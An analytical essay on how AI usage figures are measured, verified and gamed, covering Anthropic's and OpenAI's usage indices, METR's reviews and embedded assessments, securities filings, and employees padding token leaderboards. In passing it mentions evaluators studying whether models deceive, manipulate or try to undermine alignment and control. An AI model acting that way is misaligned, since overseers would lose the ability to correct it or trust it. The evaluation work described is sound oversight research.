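Anthropic's March 2026 report describes a composition effect, in which an average changes only because the mix of people or tasks has changed. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the share of computer and mathematical tasks rose by 14% in the API data and fell by 18% on Claude.ai, as much of the coding moved to Claude Code.

When coding conversations move from chat to a coding agent, the automation share in chat can fall even as the overall share rises. In an invented example, people have 100 conversations in chat. Of these, 40 are about coding, and 60% of those are automated, compared with 30% of the other 60, so the overall share is 42%. Then 20 of the coding conversations move to a coding agent, where 80% are automated. If 60% of the coding conversations left in chat are still automated, the share in chat falls to 37.5%, while the share across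 chat and the agent rises to 46%.

| Automated conversations | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Coding in chat | 24 of 40 | 12 of 20 |
| Other topics in chat | 18 of 60 | 18 of 60 |
| Coding with the agent | – | 16 of 20 |
| **All chat** | 42 of 100 (42%) | 30 of 80 (37.5%) |
| **Chat and agent together** | 42 of 100 (42%) | 46 of 100 (46%) |

An index that covered only chat would show automation falling by 4.5 points, even though overall automation rose by 4 points. People who stayed in chat delegate exactly as much as before, but coding, which is more automated, now makes up a smaller share of their chat use.

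Adding the agent's records to the index doesn't entirely solve the problem, because a Claude Code job reaches the API as many small calls. If each of the 20 agent jobs became ten records with the same label as the job, the combined share would be 190 out of 280, or 68%. To get the correct share of 46%, an index must cover both products and count whole jobs.

The movement of coding between products is hard to see in Anthropic's published figures. Computer and mathematical tasks made up 36% of Claude.ai conversations in the September 2025 report and 35% in the March 2026 report, whereas a fall of 18% from 36% would have left about 30%. The likely explanation is that Anthropic switched from the 2010 edition of O\*NET's occupation codes to the 2019 edition, as it mentions in another footnote, which changed the category while people were moving between products.

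Growth in the number of users can similarly hide a rise in AI research. In the February data, AI research was among the topics whose users had been using Claude the longest, while newer users were more likely to ask about sports scores or food for a party. If conversations about AI research increase from 1,000 to 1,500 while the total increases from 100,000 to 300,000, AI research grows by half but its share falls from 1% to 0.5%.

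Some work use may also be moving out of the ChatGPT data. The share of consumer messages related to work fell steadily between July 2024 and December 2025, according to Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026). Some workers have probably switched to employer-paid accounts, which the data exclude. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) adds that Codex, which is also excluded, is probably drawing technical work away from ChatGPT. But personal use was also growing quickly. The 2025 study found that work messages were still increasing, though more slowly than personal ones. A falling share of work messages therefore doesn't show that people are using AI less for work.

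Anthropic's June 2026 report shows one way to separate a change in what people use AI to make from a change in how much they delegate. Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher than chat and Cowork conversations on the 1-to-5 autonomy scale. By comparing sessions that produced the same kind of output, Anthropic found that about a third of this gap came from differences in what people were making, and the rest from people delegating more when they made the same things. This comparison can't show whether Claude Code causes people to delegate more, because people who like to delegate may prefer Claude Code. The same calculation would be useful for changes over time.

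### Other vendors, surveys and public code

OpenAI now updates its ChatGPT statistics regularly. The October 2026 edition of *Signals individual data* runs to September 2026 but still excludes business accounts and Codex, so OpenAI warns that it probably underrepresents business and technical use. The sample, which OpenAI's *Data dictionary* puts at 100,000 messages a month, is also rather small for studying research use. A topic that made up 0.1% of use would appear in about 100 of those messages, and chance alone could easily change that number by 20 in either direction.

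OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* covers the business customers missing from those statistics. Writing was still their most common use of ChatGPT, but coding and operating systems or agents made up nearly 75% of their messages to agents. Technical work therefore makes up between a few per cent and about three quarters of OpenAI usage, depending on the plan and the product.

| Source | Records | Programming, or the nearest category |
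|---|---|---|
| United Nations University, on OpenAI's 2025 study | ChatGPT, consumer plans | 4.2% of messages |
| Anthropic, September 2025 | Claude.ai, Free and Pro plans | 36% of conversations |
| Anthropic, September 2025 | API, direct customers | 44% of records |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Agents, business customers | Nearly 75% of messages, including system and agent operations |

People seem to use Microsoft's consumer chatbot more like ChatGPT than like Claude. Microsoft researchers analysed 200,000 Bing Copilot conversations from 2024 and found that people mostly wanted help with gathering information and with writing.

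Official surveys have the advantage of including people who don't use AI. The US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they used AI to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks. Anthropic reports that 9.7% said yes in early August 2025, up from 3.7% in autumn 2023. In the information sector, which includes software publishers, the share was one in four. These figures are more than a year old and adoption has probably risen since, but an index full of heavy users can still describe only a small part of the economy.

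Surveys also have problems. Anthropic's report cites a 2025 Gallup poll in which 40% of US employees said they used AI at work, about four times the Census figure for businesses. Both figures could be right, because a company with 50,000 employees counts as one business, and someone who asks ChatGPT to improve an email may not think of this as using AI to produce goods or services. A yes to the Census question also doesn't distinguish a company where one person tried a chatbot from one where agents write most of the code.

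Outsiders can count AI-assisted commits in public code repositories. Coding agents such as Claude Code can add a line to each commit that credits the agent as co-author, so anyone can search for these lines and compare several vendors' agents at once. The count misses code that people paste in from a chat and code from developers who have turned off the credit. It is nearly useless for measuring AI use in frontier model research, because companies keep their training code private. Open-source developers can also share their agent sessions. Johnston and colleagues cite SWE-chat, a 2026 collection of real coding-agent sessions in which use varies widely and people often correct the agents.

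The companies' statistics about their own staff are therefore the only direct evidence on AI research at the leading companies. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August 2026 interactive agents were running for six hours for every hour Anthropic employees worked. Such company-wide figures probably understate researchers' use and don't show the large differences between employees. Johnston and colleagues report that the median OpenAI employee had Codex running for 2.5 hours on 11 June, while employees at the 99th percentile averaged about 71 hours a day by running several agents at once.

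Both companies suggest that their own staff's use of AI may predict how everyone else will use it. Johnston and colleagues found some evidence for this. OpenAI's internal use in the second half of 2025 looked much like business customers' use in mid-2026, which suggests a lag of about six months to a year. However, OpenAI doesn't limit how much AI its employees use, trains them to use Codex, and employs people who already know the models well. A hospital or bank that pays for every token may never use agents in the same way. We also can't infer much from Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures about how quickly Google or DeepSeek is automating its research.

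### What reweighting and linked surveys can repair

The usual remedy for a lopsided sample is to reweight it, so that each group counts in proportion to its size in the target population:

weight = share of the target population ÷ share of the sample

Anthropic's June 2026 survey shows how large the corrections might need to be. Roughly 30% of its about 9,700 respondents worked in computing and mathematical occupations, compared with 4% of US workers. Matching US employment would mean giving each respondent in this group a weight of about 0.13 (4 ÷ 30) and everyone else a weight of about 1.37 (96 ÷ 70). If the automation share were 60% for the computing group and 40% for the others, the unweighted average would be 46% and the reweighted one about 41%.

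Reweighting makes the results less precise. Only 12% of the respondents were women. If women make up half of the target population, each woman's answers would have to count about seven times as much as each man's. The average would be only about as precise as one from a sample of 4,100 people, half of them women.

Weighting also can't replace people who are missing from the sample. Anthropic invited a random sample of Claude users, but some didn't respond, and it excluded anyone with fewer than five sessions in the period. The builders who remain probably use AI much more than most builders, and giving their answers more weight doesn't change that. If only three respondents developed frontier models, no weights could make them a good sample of AI researchers.

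The example of coding leaving chat shows another limit. Suppose that the 20 coding conversations that moved were already 80% automated in chat, and the 20 that stayed were 40% automated. If everyone works as before, the true total stays at 42%, but the automation share in chat falls to 32.5% because the people who delegated most have left. Reweighting the chats so that coding again makes up 40% of them raises the share only to 34%, because the remaining coding conversations are less automated than the ones that moved.

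Anthropic linked survey answers to each respondent's sessions across Claude.ai, Cowork and Claude Code, so a person who moves from one of these products to another stays in the data. If Anthropic surveyed the same people again a year later, it could tell whether they were delegating more or had just changed products. However, a respondent who switched to OpenAI's Codex would still seem to be using AI less.

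The link also shows that task shares can misrepresent users' occupations. Managers made up 23% of respondents, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions, apparently because managers mostly use Claude for other things.

Anthropic could also check how unusual its survey respondents are. Most organisations that run surveys know little about the people who don't reply, but Anthropic has usage records for them too. It could compare, for instance, how much the two groups use Claude Code or how often they delegate whole tasks. This would show whether the survey mainly reached heavy users, but not whether the two groups have different opinions about AI.

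To study all software work, researchers would need to start from a list of software workers instead of Claude users. They could ask each person which AI tools they use, if any, and request permission to link their records from several vendors. A study of AI research inside Anthropic or OpenAI wouldn't need a sample, because each company knows who its researchers are and has the records of their sessions with its own models.

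## What outsiders can verify

The companies hold the records behind every usage figure, so an outsider can check only what a company chooses to release. Take Anthropic's statement that 45% of Claude.ai conversations in November 2025 counted as automation. Someone who doubted it would want to know:

- whether the figures for single tasks add up to 45% (the arithmetic)
- whether Claude gave the conversations the right labels (the classifier)
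- whether Anthropic drew the conversations in the way it describes (the sample)
- whether the logs are complete and genuine (the underlying records)
- whether 45% supports the conclusions that people base on it (the interpretation).

A figure can pass one of these checks and fail another. If Claude labelled 20,000 conversations in a million as feedback loops when they were task iteration, the totals would still add up, but the automation share would be two percentage points too high.

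| Figures | What outsiders can check | What they have to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Economic Index | Arithmetic on released aggregates; the classifier, but only on public chats; interpretation | The classifier's accuracy on Claude's own traffic; the sample; the records |
| OpenAI's *Signals* | Arithmetic on released aggregates; interpretation | The classifier's accuracy on ChatGPT messages; the sample; the records |
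| Company figures on AI's part in their own research, such as the R&D Automation Index | Interpretation, and a little of the arithmetic | Nearly everything else |

When Anthropic launched the Economic Index, Axios reported that the company was publishing all its data so that outside researchers could review them. The data were counts and percentages, not conversations. Outsiders can still use them to regroup the interaction modes, as Jadhav and Danve did, and others can check the regrouping. In July 2026, Anthropic (2026) launched a connector that lets people explore the same data by asking Claude questions, which makes the data easier to use but no easier to verify.

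Privacy is a good reason not to publish customers' conversations, but a much weaker reason to withhold records of how a company's own engineers work, because those sessions are company business. The main obstacle to publishing those records is secrecy. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explains that some of its information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. Those details are also among the best evidence of how fast research is progressing.

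### Letting outsiders ask the questions

In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups design their own studies of Claude use: the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR. Each studied roughly 250,000 conversations from Claude.ai or Claude Code in April and May. Anthropic believes these were the first public, independent studies by outsiders of an AI company's own usage data.

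The groups used the tool formerly called Clio. A researcher wrote a question, such as what type of guidance a person was asking for, and Claude answered it for every conversation. The tool then sorted the answers into categories. After Anthropic reviewed the output for legal and privacy problems, the researchers received the categories and the percentage of conversations in each, but they never saw the conversations themselves.

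This made it hard to notice badly worded questions. Claude's answers depend on a question's exact wording, and poor wording can put conversations into misleading categories. Anthropic's analysts revise their questions many times over several weeks to avoid this. The outside groups couldn't, because each new set of results would have needed another privacy review. They tested their questions on WildChat instead, where they could read the chats and check the labels. But people use WildChat more for casual and creative purposes, and some questions that had worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude's data.

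The contracts let Anthropic review the findings for user privacy, confidential information, research accuracy and anything that could help people break its usage rules. They also allowed the groups to publish results inconvenient for Anthropic. Anthropic altered or removed some categories that described how users had got around its safeguards, and told the researchers which ones and why. These changes affected less than 5% of categories and conversations in each study, so they probably had little effect on the main results.

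The Stanford group found that people set the direction in nearly three quarters of conversations, with Claude assisting. This fits Anthropic's finding that users make about 70% of the planning decisions in Claude Code. The agreement offers some support for the finding because researchers outside the company chose the question. However, in both cases Claude labelled the conversations and Anthropic drew the sample, so the same mistake could have affected both results.

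METR came closest to testing the classifier. Its study of coding agents relies on Claude's estimates of how long tasks would have taken without AI, so METR compared such estimates with known completion times from an earlier study of developers. The two were correlated, according to Anthropic's summary of the early results. An audit that Anthropic commissioned from Imperial College London covered the privacy of the data shared with the researchers, not the accuracy of the labels.

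The pilot gave outsiders a say in the questions and the interpretation. It didn't let them check the sample or the records, and gave them only limited ways to check the classifier. A better test of the classifier would use transcripts outsiders are allowed to read, such as the 5,305 Claude Code transcripts METR already has from its own staff. If Anthropic's tool labelled these and METR labelled a few hundred of them by hand, comparing the labels would give an error rate for real agent sessions, though only for the kind of work METR does.

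Anthropic found the pilot slow and expensive to run, and is still deciding whether it can offer the same access to more groups.

### A survey of sixteen employees

METR has also reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that its models don't yet pose a serious danger. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low. The model had done too well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests for the results to rule anything out, so the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important survey question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

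In May, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the survey of 16 employees provided little evidence about the level of risk. The lowest possible answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Anthropic would have got the same result whether all 16 thought the chance was 40% or 1%, a difference that is crucial to a claim that the risk is very low.

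Five of the 16 first gave a higher answer. Anthropic sent them direct messages and reported that the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. This may well be true, and METR, which saw only summaries of the exchanges, had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone. But Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, so nobody would have found out if some of the other eleven had misunderstood the question in the opposite direction.

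The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Anthropic told employees at the top of the survey that their responses would be a main input on ruling "out or in" ASL-4, a level in its safety policy for more dangerous models. Anthropic also put the key question in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR considered the framing and the small sample minor problems, but it considered the wide range covered by the lowest answer a significant one.

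METR also found a mistake in the count. Anthropic had written that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five employees Anthropic had messaged never answered the question directly, and Anthropic had counted this person as a no. In fact, 15 people put the chance below 50% and one didn't answer. METR listed this as a significant issue in the original version of its review, but removed it from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

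One answer out of 16 makes little difference to the result. But METR discovered the mistake only because Anthropic had told it about the follow-ups in private correspondence. Someone who had only the public report could have criticised the interpretation but had no way to recount the answers.

METR doubted the survey partly because developers in its own experiments had misjudged how much AI was helping them. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, also consider their measurements of working time unreliable for developers who run several agents at once. So even an auditor with every log from an AI company might not know how many hours a researcher had spent on a task.

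METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but mainly for other reasons. It had run its own tests of Opus 4.6, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. Anthropic had also given METR details of its analysis of internal model use and some benchmark results, which METR found informative but not sufficient. For future reports, METR recommended a larger survey with neutral wording and an option such as "<1%". It also recommended tracking spending on AI research and algorithmic efficiency, which is how little computing power is needed to reach a given level of ability.

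### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR had much better access when it assessed Anthropic's research between 12 August and 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that about two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment, holding around fifteen interviews and reviewing data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI usage. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free tokens for the analysis. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that Anthropic could decline individual requests and that METR relied on records and interviews and did not try the unreleased models.

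Most of the METR team concluded that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models were getting better at roughly double the rate seen between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called AECI. In METR's main analysis, AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio was 1.4. The difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks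 less than other companies do.

METR had access to unreleased models and learned when each model had become available to most of Anthropic's staff, so it could place models that the public had never used on the same timeline as the others. These internal models make it hard to argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same, which Mowshowitz points out one could argue from the public models alone. He notes that adding the latest internal model raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

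METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration is harder to check. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much came from AI. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher named hiring as probably the biggest factor.

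#### What METR made of the usage data

Usage figures play only a small part in METR's published argument. The central estimate is based on AECI, which measures what models can do, not how much people use them. According to a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, METR also received metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning, the computing power used for each, forecasts for a future model, and Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work. Those analyses may draw on telemetry, and the data on AI usage may have influenced the 80% figure. But because most of the key evidence is redacted, outsiders can't tell how much weight METR gave to the analyses or the usage data.

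METR treated one measure of staff productivity as very loose evidence. In informal Slack polls, where people voted with emoji reactions, Anthropic's employees reported on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work.

The polls don't necessarily contradict the estimate that progress has only doubled. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much labour has to speed up for progress to double. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment and didn't see the unredacted version. If training compute grows as before, progress can double only if researchers find efficiency improvements more than twice as fast, perhaps two to three times. If those improvements depend equally on labour and on computing power for experiments, labour has to speed up by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. New ideas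 also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra suggests that the labour speedup might now be about 10 times.

This makes the figure of 12 look plausible but only weakly confirms it, because other reasonable assumptions give very different results. Under Redwood's equation, a labour uplift of only 5.3 would double the pace of AI progress, and an uplift of 12 would nearly triple it. Anthropic's staff could have reported 5 or 12, and either figure would have seemed to support METR's estimate.

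#### What Anthropic took out

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the assessment. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted information, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. METR reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

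This reason is plausible, since a lab that learned which parts of Anthropic's training had improved fastest would know where to look for its own improvements. It also makes the problem hard to solve, because evidence that reveals more about why research is speeding up is probably more useful to competitors. Brinsa quotes a post by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check. METR warned that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

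With the assessment, most readers have to trust METR instead of Anthropic. That is an improvement, because METR doesn't sell Claude and has criticised Anthropic's reports before. But METR describes much of the redacted evidence as open to several interpretations, so another team with the same files might have reached a different number.

Even a public conclusion can change as other people repeat it. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarises the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago. But METR's estimate covered well-specified tasks, and it is unclear how far the acceleration extends to more open-ended work. Anyone can check such a summary against the original.

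#### The August risk report

The access also let METR compare what Anthropic had written privately with what it had told the public. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speedup could plausibly exceed a factor of two. METR used the private numbers to calculate the acceleration implied by one leading indicator and got a factor of 1.97.

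A factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold there. According to Cotra, Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if AI plausibly explains the difference. An estimate of 1.97 is below two, but the uncertainty is many times larger than the 0.03 gap. A reader who saw only "not yet by a factor of 2" could easily have assumed a much lower figure, such as 1.3.

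METR judged that the public report had understated the acceleration and that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

### Embedded evaluators

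In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team what it calls employee-like access. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to the team's reports but can't veto them. This is a clear improvement on the terms of METR's review of the February risk report, for which METR had accepted a general right of veto. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a later review of Anthropic's arguments about misaligned models, was subject to the same right of veto and was based only on the company's internal version of the report.

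| METR's work | What METR could see | Anthropic's rights over publication | What Anthropic redacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of the February risk report | Non-public documents and correspondence | Veto and redaction | Nothing |
| Review by Jurkovic and colleagues | Internal risk report | Veto and redaction | Nothing |
| Assessment of research acceleration | Extensive internal data and interviews | Redaction of non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

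Anthropic redacted the most where METR had seen the most. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of a company's openness, since an evaluator who has seen only a polished report may have little that needs redacting.

Employee-like access could include usage figures, and METR had already reviewed data on AI usage for its assessment. With enough time, the team could regrade a random sample of tasks from the R&D Automation Index, or look for work that left no trace in Slack. Anthropic hasn't announced either check. It has promised that METR will publish risk assessments, but reviewers assessing whether a model is dangerous may not prioritize an accurate count of AI-led tasks.

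OpenAI's programme is narrower. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside evaluators "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the assessors. They work within agreed scopes and publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

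The assessors' published plans are about how models behave. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of reviewing OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine attempts to align or control them. Part of that work concerns models that OpenAI's staff use, so the team may well see many of the agent sessions behind OpenAI's usage statistics. But it will be looking for subversion, not checking whether agents run for 3.1 workdays per workday of human labour.

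Apollo Research secured the right to explain publicly what conditions and limits it worked under. A similar right would be valuable for usage figures, because a statement such as "we asked how the company counts AI-written lines and it declined to tell us" would help readers decide how much to trust a percentage.

### Securities filings and auditors

A company must file a registration statement, known as an S-1, before it sells shares to the public in the United States. Cotra reports that Anthropic wrote in its S-1 that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. In an amendment of 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold. It based this statement on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed.

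Anthropic also included usage figures in a securities filing. According to an October 2026 Infobae report, the company said in the filing that Claude wrote over 90% of its code contributions in September and that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level.

The law gives companies a strong reason to be careful about such statements. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares can sue if the registration statement contained an untrue statement of a material fact or left out a fact needed to keep it from being misleading. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Statements of opinion are harder to challenge. A shareholder who challenged Anthropic's stated expectations for future models would generally have to show that the company didn't really hold them, got a supporting fact wrong, or left out facts needed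 to keep the statement from being misleading.

This liability doesn't mean anyone has checked the 90%. Financial auditors don't normally certify what share of a company's code an AI wrote. A mistake also creates liability only if it is material, meaning it would matter to a reasonable investor, and reporting 90% when the true share is 86% might not. Shareholders usually sue after the share price falls, which may happen years later and for unrelated reasons.

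The filing's figure of 45 may also use a different definition from earlier reports. Anthropic had previously reported that its typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter as in 2024, so either output grew more than fivefold in one quarter or the two figures measure different things. In 2020 guidance, the US Securities and Exchange Commission told companies to define such metrics and disclose material changes in how they calculate them. This should help, but a definition that is clear to investors may still be of little use for studying research automation.

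Outside auditors could in principle check the usage records. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, companies pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. It is far from certain that these auditors will look at usage figures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, notes that OpenAI presents its embedded assessments as meeting its commitments under the accord. If such assessments are enough, a company can meet its commitments without anyone checking its usage data.

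Auditors also need specific claims to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing AI companies is premature because they don't make structured, standardised claims about safety that someone could cleanly verify or falsify. Many usage figures have the same problem. Accountants can audit revenue because detailed rules define what counts as revenue, but no such rules define when AI "leads" a task. An auditor could confirm that Anthropic had followed its own grading instructions and still not know whether another company would have reached 26% with the same evidence.

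Claude's share of merged code would be a good figure to audit first, because it is closer to a plain fact than most usage figures. An auditor could pick 500 merged lines at random and trace each one to the session or person that produced it. If the true share were 80%, the margin of error would be about 3.5 percentage points. The auditor would need access to the code and the session logs, but could publish the percentage without revealing either. Anthropic's attribution system is known to miss some of Claude's lines, and the audit would also show how many it misses.

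Congress could demand the evidence without the companies' consent. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thinks legislators should ask for METR's full assessment. With a subpoena, Congress could obtain the redacted evidence, including METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, and keep commercially sensitive parts confidential. But the data is ambiguous and left METR and Anthropic's own researchers uncertain, so congressional staff would probably need people with similar expertise to interpret it.

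## How the figures can be manipulated

Suppose an AI lab reports that AI led 30% of its research in spring and 40% in autumn, although its researchers worked in much the same way in both seasons. An auditor who looked into the rise might find any of these explanations:

- Someone altered the records, for example by marking code that people wrote as the agent's.
- The lab picked a definition or a release date that made the rise look bigger.
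- Researchers knew that the lab was counting, so they sent work through the agent that they could have done just as quickly themselves.
- Nobody meant to change anything, but the lab had replaced its grading model and the new one was more generous.

Only altering the records involves a lie, and no published evidence shows an AI company doing that with usage data. A company has little need to, because the choice of definition can change the message completely. Anthropic published three figures from the August grades for its R&D Automation Index: AI did none of the work fully autonomously, led 26% of it, and at least collaborated on more than 90%. A company could truthfully publish only the first figure to sound reassuring, or only the last to impress.

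The choice of start date can also change a growth figure substantially. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic estimated how much faster its models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index had been rising. Scores rose 1.86 times as fast after the release of Claude Opus 4.5 as before it, and 4.28 times as fast after the release of Opus 4.6, though the later date left only about two months of data. Anthropic gave both estimates, but a company could report only the higher one without saying anything false.

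When figures change quickly, publishing a few weeks earlier or later can change the number reported. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, six weeks before he discussed an estimate of about 1.9.

### Goodhart's law and the token leaderboards

According to Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. The best-documented cases involving AI use come from large technology companies, where employees competed to use the most tokens, a practice known as "tokenmaxxing".

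A Meta employee built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics", which tracked more than 85,000 colleagues and gave the heaviest users titles such as "Token Legend". *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) reports that staff used over 60 trillion tokens in 30 days and that some left agents working for hours to raise their counts. The top user used 281 billion tokens, which would cost about $1.4 million at $5 per million tokens. *The Pulse*, from the industry newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, adds that people at the top of the ranking produced throwaway work, as anyone could see from their prompt logs. The leaderboard went offline two days after the press reported on it. The Pragmatic Engineer says that Meta abolished it, but Meta told Fortune that the employee chose to take it down.

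Amazon employees ran the company's internal AI tool on trivial tasks to climb a leaderboard, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Roytburg's *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (2026). Amazon had told them that token counts wouldn't affect performance reviews, but several employees thought managers were watching anyway. Amazon had scrapped the leaderboard by June, according to Constantin's *Tokenminimizing* (2026). The padding apparently continued, because at the end of October WOAI's *Amazon Warns Their Workers to Stop "Tokenmaxxing"* (2026) reported that the company was still telling workers not to pad their AI use.

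These reports show that employees padded their use, but not by how much. Even a small group could have had a large effect. The average Meta employee used about 700 million tokens in those 30 days, and the top user used as many as 400 average colleagues combined. If 1% of the staff had run pointless agents at a tenth of the top user's rate, they would have accounted for about 40% of the company's total, while the median employee's count would hardly have changed. A median, such as OpenAI's figure of $600 of inference a day for its researchers, is therefore much harder to inflate than a total or an average.

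OpenAI has an employee leaderboard too. Munis reports that the top-ranked employee used 210 billion tokens in one week in March, within the period covered by OpenAI's published statistics on its researchers' agents. The leaderboard gives employees a reason to pad their use, although heavy use isn't evidence of padding and none of these reports describes padding at OpenAI. OpenAI could check a sample of its heaviest users' sessions for pointless work.

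Goodhart's law applies only if someone cares about a figure and can change it more easily than the thing it is supposed to measure. An employee on a leaderboard meets both conditions. Consumer data are fairly safe because someone who asks Claude.ai to fix a spreadsheet, and has never heard of the automation share, has no reason to manipulate it. Business data are less safe because usage inflated by a customer also appears in the vendor's records. If some of Meta's idle agents ran on Claude through Anthropic's own API, Anthropic may have counted their work as automation without knowing that nobody wanted the results.

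Targets can also do some good. Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, told Fortune that most people won't try a new way of working unless they have an incentive. Some employees who started using agents to climb a leaderboard presumably kept using them because they were useful. Useful AI work at Meta was probably growing, though the token counts may have greatly exaggerated how much.

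### Comparison with benchmarks

Usage data are arguably harder to inflate than benchmark scores. Because a benchmark is a fixed set of problems, a developer can train a model on similar problems, or on leaked copies of the real ones, and raise its score without making it much more useful. A usage index has no set answers to train on, since it depends on the choices of millions of people, most of whom have no stake in the result. Faking those choices would take a lot of traffic. For example, raising an automation share from 45% to 46% would require adding about 1.9 million fully automated conversations to every 100 million real ones.

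Padding is also expensive. The Pragmatic Engineer estimates that the tokens Meta used in 30 days would have cost $900 million at Anthropic's API prices, and perhaps more than $100 million even after discounts. Constantin reports that AT&T, Meta, Uber and Walmart have started to limit employees' AI use as costs have risen. An AI lab that padded its own figures would use up chips it needs for experiments. If agents take up a large and growing share of a lab's computing power for many months, padding is an unlikely explanation.

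The figures that matter most for research automation are much easier to manipulate than the others. If a topic makes up 0.5% of 100 million conversations, about half a million extra conversations on it would double its share. Figures from inside a lab are even easier to change. If each of the 378 specific tasks in Anthropic's index counted equally, moving 15 of them from "collaborates" to "leads" would raise the AI-led share from 26% to 30%. Researchers might be able to move a task that is close to the line between those two categories by leaving out a single instruction.

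Product decisions can also change usage figures, whether or not anyone intends to affect the index. Although a developer can't train a model on the automation share itself, it can train the model to ask fewer clarifying questions, and some conversations would then count as directive instead of task iteration. If a coding agent stopped asking for permission by default, the share of sessions without manual approval would jump immediately, even if users trusted the agent no more than before.

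Token counts are especially sensitive to how agents work. Constantin reports that agentic tools, which call a model repeatedly, tripled companies' AI bills even as the price per token fell sharply. Token use must therefore have grown far more than threefold, but the amount of finished work may not have.

Cutting costs can also change the figures. ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades* (2026) describes growing interest in model routing, in which software sends easy requests to cheap models and harder ones to more capable models. A bank that started routing its requests might automate as much as before, but the maker of the expensive model would receive fewer requests from the bank, most of them hard. That company's index could then show people giving AI more demanding work, even though the bank had only changed which models handled its requests.

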